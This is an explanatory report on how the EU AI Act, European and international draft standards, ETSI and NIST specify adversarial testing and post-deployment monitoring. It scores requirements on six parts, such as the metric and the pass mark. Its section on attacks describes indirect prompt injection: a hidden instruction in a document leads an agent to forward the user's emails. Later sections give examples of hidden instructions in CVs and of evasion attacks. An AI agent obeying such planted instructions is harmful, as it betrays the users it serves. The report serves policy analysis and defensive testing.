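# How concretely AI governance standards specify adversarial testing and post-deployment monitoring

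## What standards regulate, and what makes a requirement concrete

AI governance standards are the laws, technical standards and voluntary frameworks that set rules for how companies build, test and run AI systems. Many call for robustness, meaning that a system keeps working when someone attacks it or conditions change, and many call for monitoring, meaning that someone keeps measuring the system once it is in use. Some texts name the attack to test against and the result that counts as a pass, while others call for "appropriate" robustness and leave the company to decide what that means. Anyone relying on a company's statement that it complies can learn from it only what the text specifically requires.

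### Who writes the texts, and what force they have

Legislatures write binding law, and public authorities enforce it. The main example for AI is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, with fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. Dhiman notes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) that the Act bases its duties on an AI system's intended purpose and each party's role. A provider develops a system or markets it under its own name, and a deployer uses it professionally. The strictest product duties apply to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes credit scoring.

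Committees dominated by industry experts write technical standards under bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The standards have no legal force on their own, but gain it when a law refers to them or a customer writes them into a contract. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) says in *Role of Standards* (2024) that standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" or "may" for guidelines, which do not amount to a compliance regime. Many standards are also behind a paywall. NTIA found that buying the ISO and engineering-institute standards that commenters had cited would cost over $1,700.

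A management-system standard prescribes how an organisation plans, documents and reviews its work, but sets no level of performance for the product. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the first such standard for AI and has 38 controls under nine objectives. An accredited auditor can certify a company against it, typically for three years with annual check-ups. Dhiman calls it a category error to treat this certificate as evidence that a given system complies with the AI Act, because the auditor examined the organisation and the law concerns the system.

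Government agencies and other bodies also publish voluntary frameworks, which nobody certifies or enforces directly. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2025) states that its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning lacks "the force or effect of law". Laws can still give voluntary texts legal weight. For example, Colorado's original AI statute accepted the NIST framework as a basis for a legal defence, until the state repealed and replaced that statute in 2026.

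Codes of practice sit between law and voluntary guidance. Under the AI Act, independent experts drafted a code for providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Signing is voluntary and the legal duties apply either way, but signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets them.

Finally, private certification is a service in which an industry association or testing firm examines a product or an organisation against a chosen text and issues a certificate. The certificate has value because buyers, insurers or partners ask for it. If the text contains no pass mark for resistance to attack, the certificate is not evidence that the product resisted an attack.

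These texts often build on one another, so detail missing from one may appear in another. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes five layers: laws, standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools and metrics, and certification. Governments and multilateral organisations are responsible for the first layer and standards bodies for the next two. Academia and industry supply the tools, and developers and auditors carry out the certification. A law that requires robustness without specifying a test may rely on a standard to supply one, so one has to check whether the standard does.

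### Attacks

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail. For example, an attacker who can inspect the model a car uses to classify road signs can calculate small changes to a picture of a stop sign that push the model's output towards "speed limit", while a person still sees a stop sign. NIST lists this misreading among the well-known cases. It calls the altered input an adversarial example and the method evasion, because the attacker changes the finished model's input, not the model itself. Other attackers act earlier, by poisoning the training data.

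Prompt injection requires no calculation. An AI agent is a program that lets a language model choose actions, such as opening files or sending email, and feeds the results back to the model. A user might ask an agent to summarise a supplier's document that contains, in white text on a white page, an instruction to forward the user's recent emails to an outside address. The model receives the user's request and the document's contents as text through the same channel, and may act on both. The user is the victim, and the attacker never uses the agent. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection.

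Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps its intended behaviour under such attacks. It is meaningful only relative to a threat model, which describes what the attacker knows, can change and wants. Threat models range from what NIST calls white-box, where the attacker knows the model's architecture and training data, to black-box, where the attacker can do little more than send queries and read the answers. A system may hold up well against black-box attacks and badly against white-box ones, and readers can't tell this from a report that says only that it is "robust".

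### Natural change

Systems also fail without being attacked. A lender's model, for example, might use the information on a loan application (X) to predict whether the borrower will default (y). Data drift is a change in the distribution of X, as when the lender starts advertising to students and its applicants become younger and poorer than those in its training data. Concept drift is a change in the relation between X and y. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) gives the example of a recession, in which rising unemployment changes how far a job or an income protects against default. An application identical to one from the previous year can then indicate a different risk of default.

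A model's inputs can shift without a detectable loss of performance. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) examines a fraud-detection dataset in which between 54 and 70 percent of the 376 input features had shifted in each of four later periods, so an alarm on input changes would have gone off in every period. Yet a classifier trained on the earlier data showed no statistically significant loss of performance, though the paper acknowledges that stable performance does not rule out concept drift.

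Real cases can be hard to classify under these definitions. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained models on 134,804 loans that the American lender LendingClub made in 2013 and tested them on its 2016 loans. The share of defaults had risen from 15.6 to 23.3 percent. The models still ranked applicants by risk about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities had become inaccurate, which matters if the lender uses them to set interest rates. A company that monitored only the ranking would miss this error. Shifting all the predictions by one constant on the log-odds scale corrected most of it. The team could not tell from the available data whether the applicants had become riskier or the same kind of applicant had become more likely to default, and its sensitivity check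 showed that its method would miss subtler changes.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of X and y, which includes both "virtual" drift in the inputs and "real" drift in the relation between X and y. Under that definition, a requirement to "monitor for concept drift" could refer to either kind. A company can detect virtual drift without knowing any outcomes, but real drift usually shows up only once outcomes arrive, which for a loan can take years.

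Robustness to attack and robustness to natural change require different evidence. For natural change, an engineer collects cases that resemble what the system will meet (faded stop signs, signs in snow) and measures how often it errs. An attacker searches for a case that fails, so a low average error rate is little evidence of robustness to attack. NIST treats accuracy as average-case performance and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance, and reports that optimising for one tends to reduce the other. It also notes that adversarial examples can come from the same distribution as the training data. A drift alarm may therefore miss an attack.

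Post-deployment monitoring has to cover both whether a system still works as intended and whether it is being attacked or misused. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, defines it broadly, as any type of measurement once a system is in at least partial working operation. The paper puts the first kind of check, which includes checking for drift, under functionality monitoring and the second under security monitoring. EU law calls the provider's duty "post-market monitoring".

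### The six parts of an operational requirement

To carry out a requirement, an engineer needs to know six things: which attack or change it covers, how to run the test, what to measure, what result is good enough, when to test, and what to do after a failure. An operational requirement specifies all six. A text's operational specificity is the number of these it specifies instead of leaving them to the company.

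Standards drafters already use a coarser version of this division. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a guide to writing texts that assessors can use, separates requirements for the object being assessed, test methods, and rules for assessing conformity. The finer division is useful because one part can be missing when others are present. Practitioners at the workshops behind the study by Rao and colleagues asked for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, which means they lacked a pass mark. They also asked how often to monitor, which is a question of timing, and complained that nobody had a plan for what to do once a monitor found an anomaly.

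Take an invented clause: "The system shall be appropriately robust." Now take another, also invented, for an office assistant that reads documents and sends email:

> Before release, and every 90 days afterwards, the provider shall give the assistant each of the 500 documents listed in the annex once, with the tools and permissions it has in normal use. Each document contains a hidden instruction. The assistant shall carry out the hidden instruction in no more than 10 of the 500 runs. If it exceeds that number, the provider shall, within 24 hours, switch off the assistant's ability to send email, and restore it only after the assistant passes a retest.

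| Part | "Appropriately robust" | The concrete clause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack or change covered | Open: attack, drift or both | Hidden instructions in listed documents |
| Test method | Open | One run per document, normal tools and permissions |
| Metric | Open | Attack success rate: share of runs in which the attacker gets the intended result |
| Pass mark | "Appropriately" | At most 10 in 500, or 2 percent |
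| Timing | Open | Before release, then every 90 days |
| Action after failure | Open | Email off within 24 hours, then retest |

The vague clause scores zero out of six, and the concrete clause scores six. Most real clauses will score in between. For example, "The provider shall test for prompt injection before release and document the results" specifies the timing and, loosely, the attack.

Both invented clauses say "shall". Legal force and specificity vary independently, so a voluntary guideline can contain a complete test while a binding duty gives no detail.

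Even a requirement that scores six out of six leaves some room for judgement. Someone must decide whether an assistant that drafted the stolen email and then stopped has "carried out" the instruction. An assistant's outputs also vary from run to run, so one that fails on 10 documents in one test may fail on 11 in the next.

### Whether more detail is better

A more specific standard does not necessarily produce safer systems, as the concrete clause above shows. Suppose an attacker can put 100 documents in front of an assistant that has just passed, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. The provider could also pass by training the assistant on the 500 listed documents, without making it much safer against documents that aren't on the list. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops raised this worry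 as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being informative once people are under pressure to score well on it.

There is still a serious case for detail. Agarwal and Nene argue that if a law requires an assessment but does not specify the method, different assessors will judge systems inconsistently. Giving the same system to several assessors would test this prediction. NTIA grants that a standard will stay relevant longer if it explains how to measure risk without setting a limit on it, but says that governments and users then cannot infer from compliance that the risk has been reduced to an acceptable level. Someone else has to set the limit, and NTIA doubts that standards bodies are equipped to settle such policy questions alone.

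The LendingClub study shows a benefit and a limitation of fixed thresholds. Shoeibi and colleagues wrote down their thresholds before they interpreted any results, which kept them from choosing a flattering cut-off afterwards. For instance, they counted a loss of less than 0.02 on the standard ranking score as stable. But they describe the thresholds as heuristic anchors, which they had not calibrated to what a wrong prediction would cost a lender.

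## How a legal duty in the EU AI Act is passed down to technical standards

Under EU product law, legislators set "essential requirements" in general terms, and private standards bodies write technical standards that a company may follow to meet them. The AI Act uses this method for high-risk AI systems. But by late 2026, more than three years after the European Commission first asked for standards, the standards bodies hadn't finished those for the duty to withstand attacks.

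### What Article 15 requires

Article 15(1) of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The Act doesn't define "appropriate". Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, which implies that agreed ones were missing. It puts no duty on providers and sets no deadline.

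Paragraph 4 uses "robustness" more narrowly than engineers do, to cover accidents but not attacks. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, such as backup and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs become inputs. The paragraph doesn't name data drift or concept drift, but its wording is broad enough to cover some of both.

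Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks, as part of cybersecurity. Systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. "Where appropriate", the provider's measures must address data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Prompt injection isn't on the list, but the general duty to resist attacks plausibly covers it. A company looking for an adversarial robustness test should look in the cybersecurity standard, because the robustness standard supports a different paragraph.

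Paragraph 5 supplies most of only one of the six parts of an operational requirement, the attacks covered. It gives no threat model, so a provider can decide how much knowledge to assume an attacker has. Article 9, on risk management, adds a little on timing and pass marks. Providers must test a system before they put it on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they choose in advance. Article 20 requires a provider that considers its system non-compliant to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, but a provider that has set a lenient threshold will rarely consider its system non-compliant.

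Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applications, a use the Act classes as high-risk, and some applicants hide instructions in their CVs. One company tests its software with 20 hidden instructions and accepts it even though two succeed. The other tests with 2,000 and also accepts two successes. The first company tolerates an attack success rate of 10% and the second 0.1%, but Article 15 gives no number that an authority could use to decide whether either rate is low enough.

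### The Commission's request

The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, to write harmonised standards, and they may accept or refuse. It made its first AI request in May 2023, before legislators had settled the final text of the Act. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which matched the final Act. This gave the two bodies until 31 August 2025, about ten weeks, and they missed that deadline too.

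In its standardisation request, the Commission turns the articles of the Act into a list of ten subjects with drafting instructions. Robustness and cybersecurity are separate subjects, while post-market monitoring comes under quality management. The general instructions require standards to include, "where applicable", testing procedures, "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods for assessing compliance. But the Commission also accepts "process-based" specifications, so a standard could explain how to choose a threshold without setting one.

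The Commission's specific instructions for robustness, which are two sentences long, require CEN and CENELEC to write specifications covering everything in Article 15(4). The cybersecurity specifications must likewise cover everything in Article 15(5), and drafters must also take account of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. The Commission added no metric or number for either subject. It asked for somewhat more on accuracy, where standards must require providers to select, declare, measure and validate their metrics and levels, and must supply metrics for particular kinds of system "where justified".

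The standards can also lose detail because of how the "state of the art", which they must take into account, is defined. The European Commission defines it as what people in the field accept as good practice, and notes that this doesn't necessarily include experimental research. That makes sense for a text that companies must apply for years, but it would also let a committee leave out a new attack method because nobody has yet established how to test for it.

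Another difficulty is that the same standards have to cover credit scoring, recruitment and medical devices. The Commission concedes that drafters can't always consider each intended purpose. When they can't, it asks them to give manufacturers at least a range of technical solutions to choose from.

One set of instructions helps limit the loss of detail. Each standard must include an annex, Annex Z, that matches its clauses to the legal requirements they cover and lists any relevant requirements the standard does not cover. A committee may not claim that a clause covers a legal requirement, such as Article 15(5), if the clause merely refers the reader to another standard.

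### Drafting and the Commission's early check

CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, a joint technical committee they had set up in 2021. Its working groups circulate drafts, collect comments and answer them, and members who dislike an answer can file a reconsideration request. The risk-management draft drew more than 400 of these requests, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The drafts are confidential at this stage, so the public cannot find out whether an expert proposed a pass mark and the group removed it.

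At the committee's plenary meeting in November 2025, the Commission confirmed that it would assess every requested draft before the public enquiry, to check whether it could become a harmonised standard. It had already reviewed the working draft on cybersecurity and listed the improvements needed for a presumption of conformity. The drafters responded with what ETUC calls a "comprehensive redrafting exercise". So the Commission sends weak drafts back, and drafters can add detail when they revise them. But ETUC doesn't list the improvements, and they may have concerned how well the draft matched the Act's wording more than how precisely it specified any test.

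By then the delays had led CEN and CENELEC to change their procedure. At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, their technical boards adopted measures meant to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*). A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". A draft approved at the public enquiry could also skip the formal vote that normally follows.

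Skipping the vote can delay more specific requirements, because the committee then leaves comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard. A national body could point out that a draft has no acceptance criterion, see the draft approved anyway, and have to wait for the second edition to get an answer. CEN-CENELEC describes the measures as exceptional and temporary, and says that work on the next version will begin immediately after publication.

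### Enquiry, vote and publication

In the public enquiry, national standards bodies collect comments on the draft and vote on it. Anyone in a member country may comment, but reading the draft may cost money. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's listing of the cybersecurity draft, gives a price from €149.80.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, was the first of the requested standards to reach the enquiry stage, and its draft failed. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft fell short on both the number of national members in favour and the population-weighted vote, and that it drew 1,288 comments. The project editor prepared answers to the comments, and the working group scheduled five days in London in March 2026 to go through objections to those answers. Because the draft had failed the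 enquiry, the standard could not skip the formal vote. The catalogue entry in iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) shows that this vote closed on 11 June, and CEN and CENELEC published the standard in July.

The committee thus has a reason to revise a text that fails its enquiry, but it can now postpone the revisions if the text passes narrowly. Revisions do not necessarily add detail, because commenters can object that a requirement is too strict as well as too vague.

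### Citation and presumption of conformity

A standard gains legal effect under the Act only after the Commission decides that it meets the legal requirements it is supposed to cover and then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* already called EN 18286 "harmonized", but the Commission had not yet cited it. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory changes, records that the Commission cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 and that it became applicable on 14 October 2026. The European Parliament's research service counts it as the only harmonised standard for high-risk AI so far.

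From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity. It no longer has to defend its own method point by point, and an authority that disagrees must show what is wrong. This presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system, so a provider that follows the standard in full gains no presumption that its product meets Article 15.

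The presumption of conformity also makes the content of forthcoming standards more important. If a cited cybersecurity standard required providers only to choose, justify and record a threshold, a provider that documented a poor threshold well would have a strong legal position. The Commission could prevent this by refusing to cite such a standard, but it would be judging the standard against an article that requires only an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity.

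### Where the standards stood in late 2026

JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July 2026 and had 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. Only some of these fall under the Commission's request. The table lists those most relevant to testing and monitoring; the prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Standard | Article supported | State in late 2026 |
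| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality management, including post-market monitoring | EN 18286 | 17 | Published July, cited October |
| Cybersecurity, including adversarial attacks | prEN 18282 | 15(5) | Went to enquiry in May; unpublished in October |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 (planned number) | 15(4) | Project begun in August; no draft in the German catalogue |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | With the Commission from December 2025; unpublished in October |

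The cybersecurity draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026 (iTeh's *prEN 18282*), more than eight months later than planned. In Germany the comment period ran until 15 July. The scope in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project entry repeats the list of attacks in Article 15(5) almost word for word, so the draft's declared scope adds no new kind of attack.

Work on robustness is further behind. Until early 2026 the committee planned a single standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. It expected the enquiry to start on 11 February, and by the end of January the working group had dealt with the last reconsideration requests and was about to send its final version to the Commission. By July, Luxembourg's list had Part 1 on logging, Part 2 on transparency and Part 3 on human oversight, but no part on robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for Part 5 gives 4 August 2026 as the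 start of a project on robustness alone. It lists no draft and gives no reason for the split.

The robustness draft is easy to confuse with another document. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for Part 2 still has "Accuracy and robustness" in its title and offers a draft dated January 2027, but the abstract describes a standard on transparency. This draft is most likely the transparency standard under an outdated name. The robustness drafters can presumably build on the joint text, which the working group had nearly finished, but their project began in August and still needed a lot of work.

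### The 2026 amendment

The missing standards led the EU to change the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to start the high-risk duties only once standards and other support were available. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July. The Act sorts high-risk systems by two annexes, and each now has its own date:

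- For the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the duties apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.
- For AI in products that the EU's product-safety laws already regulate, listed in Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Because the dates are now fixed, Article 15 will bind providers whether or not a robustness standard exists. According to a recital, part of the law's explanatory text, the Commission should have support measures ready in time, but the duties will start even if it doesn't.

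The timetable for a robustness standard is tight. EN 18286 took about eight and a half months to go from the close of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a robustness standard would have to complete its enquiry by mid-March 2027 to be in place when the Annex III duties begin. It could move faster if it passed at the first attempt and skipped the formal vote. The Commission's 2025 request also expires on 28 February 2027 unless the Commission extends it.

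The amendment keeps the wording of Article 15 but changes the rules around it. The Commission can no longer impose a common template for post-market monitoring plans. It must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, and the European Union presents the added flexibility as a benefit to providers. This detail was lost in the law itself, before any standards committee was involved. Article 15 also no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission may limit the application of Article 15 where the sector's own law protects people at least as well.

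If a provider has lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A recruitment tool first sold to private employers in November 2027 might therefore never have to meet Article 15, though frequent updates would make it hard to keep the design unchanged.

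### What a provider can rely on meanwhile

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider can comply without one. A provider that does so must decide what level of robustness is appropriate, choose tests, and explain both in its technical documentation. It may draw on international standards, such as the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, or on the European drafts. Using these can help it argue that it followed good practice, but none gives a presumption of conformity. The same is true of ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, which ETUC notes is not meant to become a harmonised standard under the Act.

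If standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", which are technical rules that give the same presumption of conformity. It can use them to write a robustness test into EU law without waiting for JTC 21. But it would need much of the same technical expertise, and Commission representatives have blamed a shortage of such expertise for most of the committee's delay. The amendment lists the late arrival of both standards and common specifications among its reasons for postponing the duties.

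If a high-risk system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and satisfies its security requirements, authorities must also treat it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, but only to the extent that the provider's declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act covers them. The provider therefore still has to show that its system resists attacks such as data poisoning. The amendment copied this rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find. The rule doesn't cover robustness to errors and faults under Article 15(4).

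The lack of a standard also affects who checks the system. Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance whether or not standards exist, but providers of biometric systems, including remote biometric identification, need an independent assessor (a "notified body") if there are no harmonised standards or common specifications. Some of the product laws in Annex I also let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI may use that option only if it has applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for such systems, including Article 15. Until the Commission cites standards for robustness and cybersecurity or adopts common specifications in their place, that manufacturer must pay for an outside assessment, and the assessor will have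 no harmonised robustness test to apply.

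## What the standards say about adversarial attacks

Because there is no harmonised test, an assessor could turn to several other texts. The EU's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is the most detailed of the EU drafts. The assessor could also use standards from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body; international standards on neural networks and AI management; NIST's voluntary frameworks; and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. All of these texts call for some form of testing against attack, but they differ in how much of the test they specify.

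A text can fix, delegate or omit each of the six parts of an operational requirement. It fixes a part by stating a value, as in "no more than 10 of 500 attacks may succeed". It delegates a part by requiring the company to choose a value and usually to record it, as in "the provider shall define acceptance criteria". If it omits a part, the company doesn't have to choose a value.

A standard can set a fixed pass mark or let the company choose its own. The two are easy to confuse because the system has a criterion to meet in both cases. An assessor can fail any system that misses a fixed mark. If the company chooses the mark, the assessor can still fail a company that has no criterion, can't justify it or misses it, but can't compare one company's result with another's.

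Suppose the two sellers of CV-ranking software now each test with 200 hidden instructions. The first has set its limit at 5 percent and passes with eight successful attacks, or 4 percent. The second has set its limit at 0.5 percent and fails with two, or 1 percent. The first seller's software complies even though it is four times as easy to attack.

### The draft EU cybersecurity standard

The requirements of prEN 18282 are in clauses 5 to 12, which only buyers can read. The free sample from iTeh contains the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and some of the definitions. The sample shows which parts of a test the draft addresses and how many pages each gets, but not whether a clause sets a value or leaves someone else to set it.

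Clause 10 covers the five threats that Article 15(5) lists, from data poisoning to model flaws. For each threat, the draft has separate headings for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. "Detect" means identifying an actual or attempted attack, and "control" means limiting its consequences over time. For example, a provider might address data poisoning by vetting its data suppliers (prevent), screening for odd records (detect), quarantining a suspect batch (respond), retraining the model without it (resolve) and stopping the model from making certain decisions alone (control).

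The draft's definitions extend the list of attacks in Article 15(5). They include direct and indirect prompt injection, and count tampering with documents the system retrieves during use as data poisoning. An "adversarial example" must involve a "small perturbation", which the definition does not quantify. A large sticker on a road sign might not qualify, though it would fit the draft's broader definition of model evasion. The draft covers generative AI under a single heading, 10.6, which is about a page long at most and does not use the five-way division.

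Clause 11, on verification and testing, takes up about four pages, and its headings match most of the six parts. "Life cycle triggers" is about timing. Adversarial testing has subclauses on identifying relevant attacks, designing and running the test, and what the attacker knows. Clause 11.9 is headed "Acceptance criteria". The action after a failure presumably falls under "respond" and "resolve" in clause 10. Only the metric has no heading of its own.

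The subclause on attacker knowledge addresses the threat model, which Article 15 leaves out. Test reports will become easier to compare if the subclause requires every provider to assume a white-box attacker. If it only requires providers to record their assumption, they can still test against a weak attacker, but readers of the report will know.

The draft appears to leave the pass mark for others to set, judging by its page numbers. Clause 11.9 takes up only part of page 39, which also contains red-team testing, another testing subclause and the start of the documentation clause. That is enough room for a general rule, but not for separate pass marks for credit scoring, recruitment and medical devices. The annexes are unlikely to set them either, since the only binding one lists the assets a provider must protect.

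Even if clause 11.9 set a numerical limit on the attack success rate, it would also need to specify the number of attempts. If a provider runs 50 independent attacks and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A provider could therefore appear to meet a 1 percent limit with a test far too small to show that it does.

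The draft also has no normative references, which are documents that a standard makes part of its own requirements by citing them. A committee can use one to adopt a complete test method. Without any, the draft has to set out any binding method in its own few pages.

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal. A criterion can be objective without measuring robustness. For example, two assessors could agree on whether a provider has documented a test for every relevant attack, but a system could meet that criterion while failing every test.

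Principle 3 in the introduction makes an exception where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", letting a provider use alternative measures if it justifies them in its technical documentation. There's a good case for this exception, because some providers can't run every attack. A recruitment firm that uses another company's language model over the internet can't inspect the model's weights, so it can't run a white-box attack. It could run black-box attacks instead and explain why.

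But "reasonably attainable" could also cover a test that is possible but expensive, and the provider is the first to judge. The exception's legal weight is also unclear. Under the drafting rules for standards, an introduction shouldn't contain requirements, but this one includes an instruction to apply the whole document in line with its principles. If the Commission cites the standard with this wording, providers and authorities may disagree about whether a justified alternative still gives the presumption of conformity. iTeh's catalogue lists publication as planned for January 2027, so the committee still has time to settle this.

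### ETSI's baseline requirements

ETSI's standard EN 304 223, which is free to read, sorts its provisions under 13 principles. It addresses developers, who create or adapt a model, and system operators, who deploy it. The Commission didn't request this standard for the AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

The broadest provision on attacks requires both groups to ensure that systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Taken literally, this is stricter than Article 15 because it isn't qualified by "appropriate" or "where possible". But "withstand" must mean something less than withstanding every attack, because no engineer could show that a system does that, and another provision states that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems after a company has applied its controls.

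ETSI leaves the choice of controls largely to the company. It requires system operators to choose them in light of several considerations, including cost, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". This in effect lets each company set its own pass mark, though ETSI doesn't use that term. The requirement is looser than a duty to define acceptance criteria, because a company can have a general risk tolerance without setting a numerical threshold for a particular test.

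Companies must analyse threats, and their analysis "should" address attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference, all of which concern training data. In model inversion, the attacker infers sensitive information about the training data from the model's outputs. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular record was in that data. Evasion and prompt injection are not on the list, although both fit ETSI's definition of an adversarial attack, which covers specially crafted inputs.

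Six provisions come under the principle on testing and evaluation, and only two of them use "shall":

- Developers must ensure that whatever they release has been through testing as part of a security assessment.
- Operators must test a system before they deploy it, with the developers' support.

Four of the six provisions use "should". They recommend using independent testers, sharing the findings, and checking whether outputs let users reverse-engineer the model or gain unintended influence over it. A company must test, but the provisions on who should test and what to look for are only advice. None of the six contains a metric or a pass mark.

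ETSI is firmer on timing. It requires tests before release and deployment, and it requires companies that intend to use a released model to rerun evaluations rather than just rely on the original developer's results. It also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again, but it doesn't define "major".

If developers identify a threat that they can't resolve, they must tell the system operators, who must tell the end-users. But nobody has to fix or withdraw the system, so a developer could find that prompt injection works on its product, disclose this and continue selling it.

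ETSI's (2025) non-binding guide to the earlier version of the standard is much more concrete. It works through four examples: a chatbot application, a fraud detector, a large language model platform and an open-access model from a small organisation. The chatbot's owner hires testers each year to try to break into the system, and expands this penetration test to include hidden instructions in uploaded PDFs. The fraud detector's owner tests it with transactions designed to look legitimate. The guide also names open-source tools for such tests, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and TextAttack.

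Some examples in ETSI's guide come close to an operational requirement. In one, a fraud detector's developers report that it rejects evasion attacks less often when the customer has legitimately used the vendor before, so they must have measured rejection rates separately for familiar and unfamiliar vendors. In another, a chatbot's owner turns off its email function after a prompt injection attack has abused it. But ETSI doesn't specify a minimum rejection rate, or how many successful attacks should lead an owner to turn off email. In its example of risk scoring, the guide rates indirect prompt injection "High" for a recruitment chatbot and "Low" for one that summarises internal documents. These ratings help a company decide what to test first, but not when it has tested enough.

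For test methods, the guide refers readers to a separate technical report, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI*. It describes named attack algorithms, including the Carlini/Wagner attack and DeepFool, as well as the Boundary and Square attacks for testing without knowledge of the model's internals. An engineer could build a test programme from this list. The report also covers "test adequacy criteria", such as coverage. In ordinary software testing, coverage is the share of the program that the tests have exercised. The equivalent for a neural network is based on which internal units the tests have activated. Coverage helps a tester judge whether a set of tests is thorough, but unlike an acceptance criterion, it doesn't set a limit on the number of successful attacks.

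### The ISO/IEC series on neural networks

The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals almost entirely with robustness, but Part 1 sets no requirements. That part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a 31-page technical report that surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods as background.

Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof in place of sampling. Take an image classifier f, an image x, and a limit ε on how far an attacker may change each pixel. The property to prove is that

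f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in which |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each pixel i.

A formal method produces a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. A proof covers every altered image within the limit, including ones no tester has thought of, so formal methods are better suited to assessing resistance to attacks than an average over samples.

The proof depends on the image and the ε that the company chooses. A proof for one image doesn't cover the next, and a proof for a tiny ε doesn't cover a sticker. Inconclusive results also complicate any pass mark. Suppose a company checks 1,000 images and gets 700 proofs, 200 counterexamples and 100 inconclusive results. The classifier is robust on between 70 and 80 percent of the images, so a requirement of "at least 75 percent" would need a rule for counting the inconclusive cases.

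Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), which covers statistical methods, is still a draft, though its vote among ISO members has closed. It is the clearest example of a standard that lets the organisation set its own pass mark. It states that "Thresholds shall be defined" and requires the organisation to justify its choices in the documentation. An organisation that sets no threshold when it first plans the system must set one during design and development, taking into account the network's initial performance.

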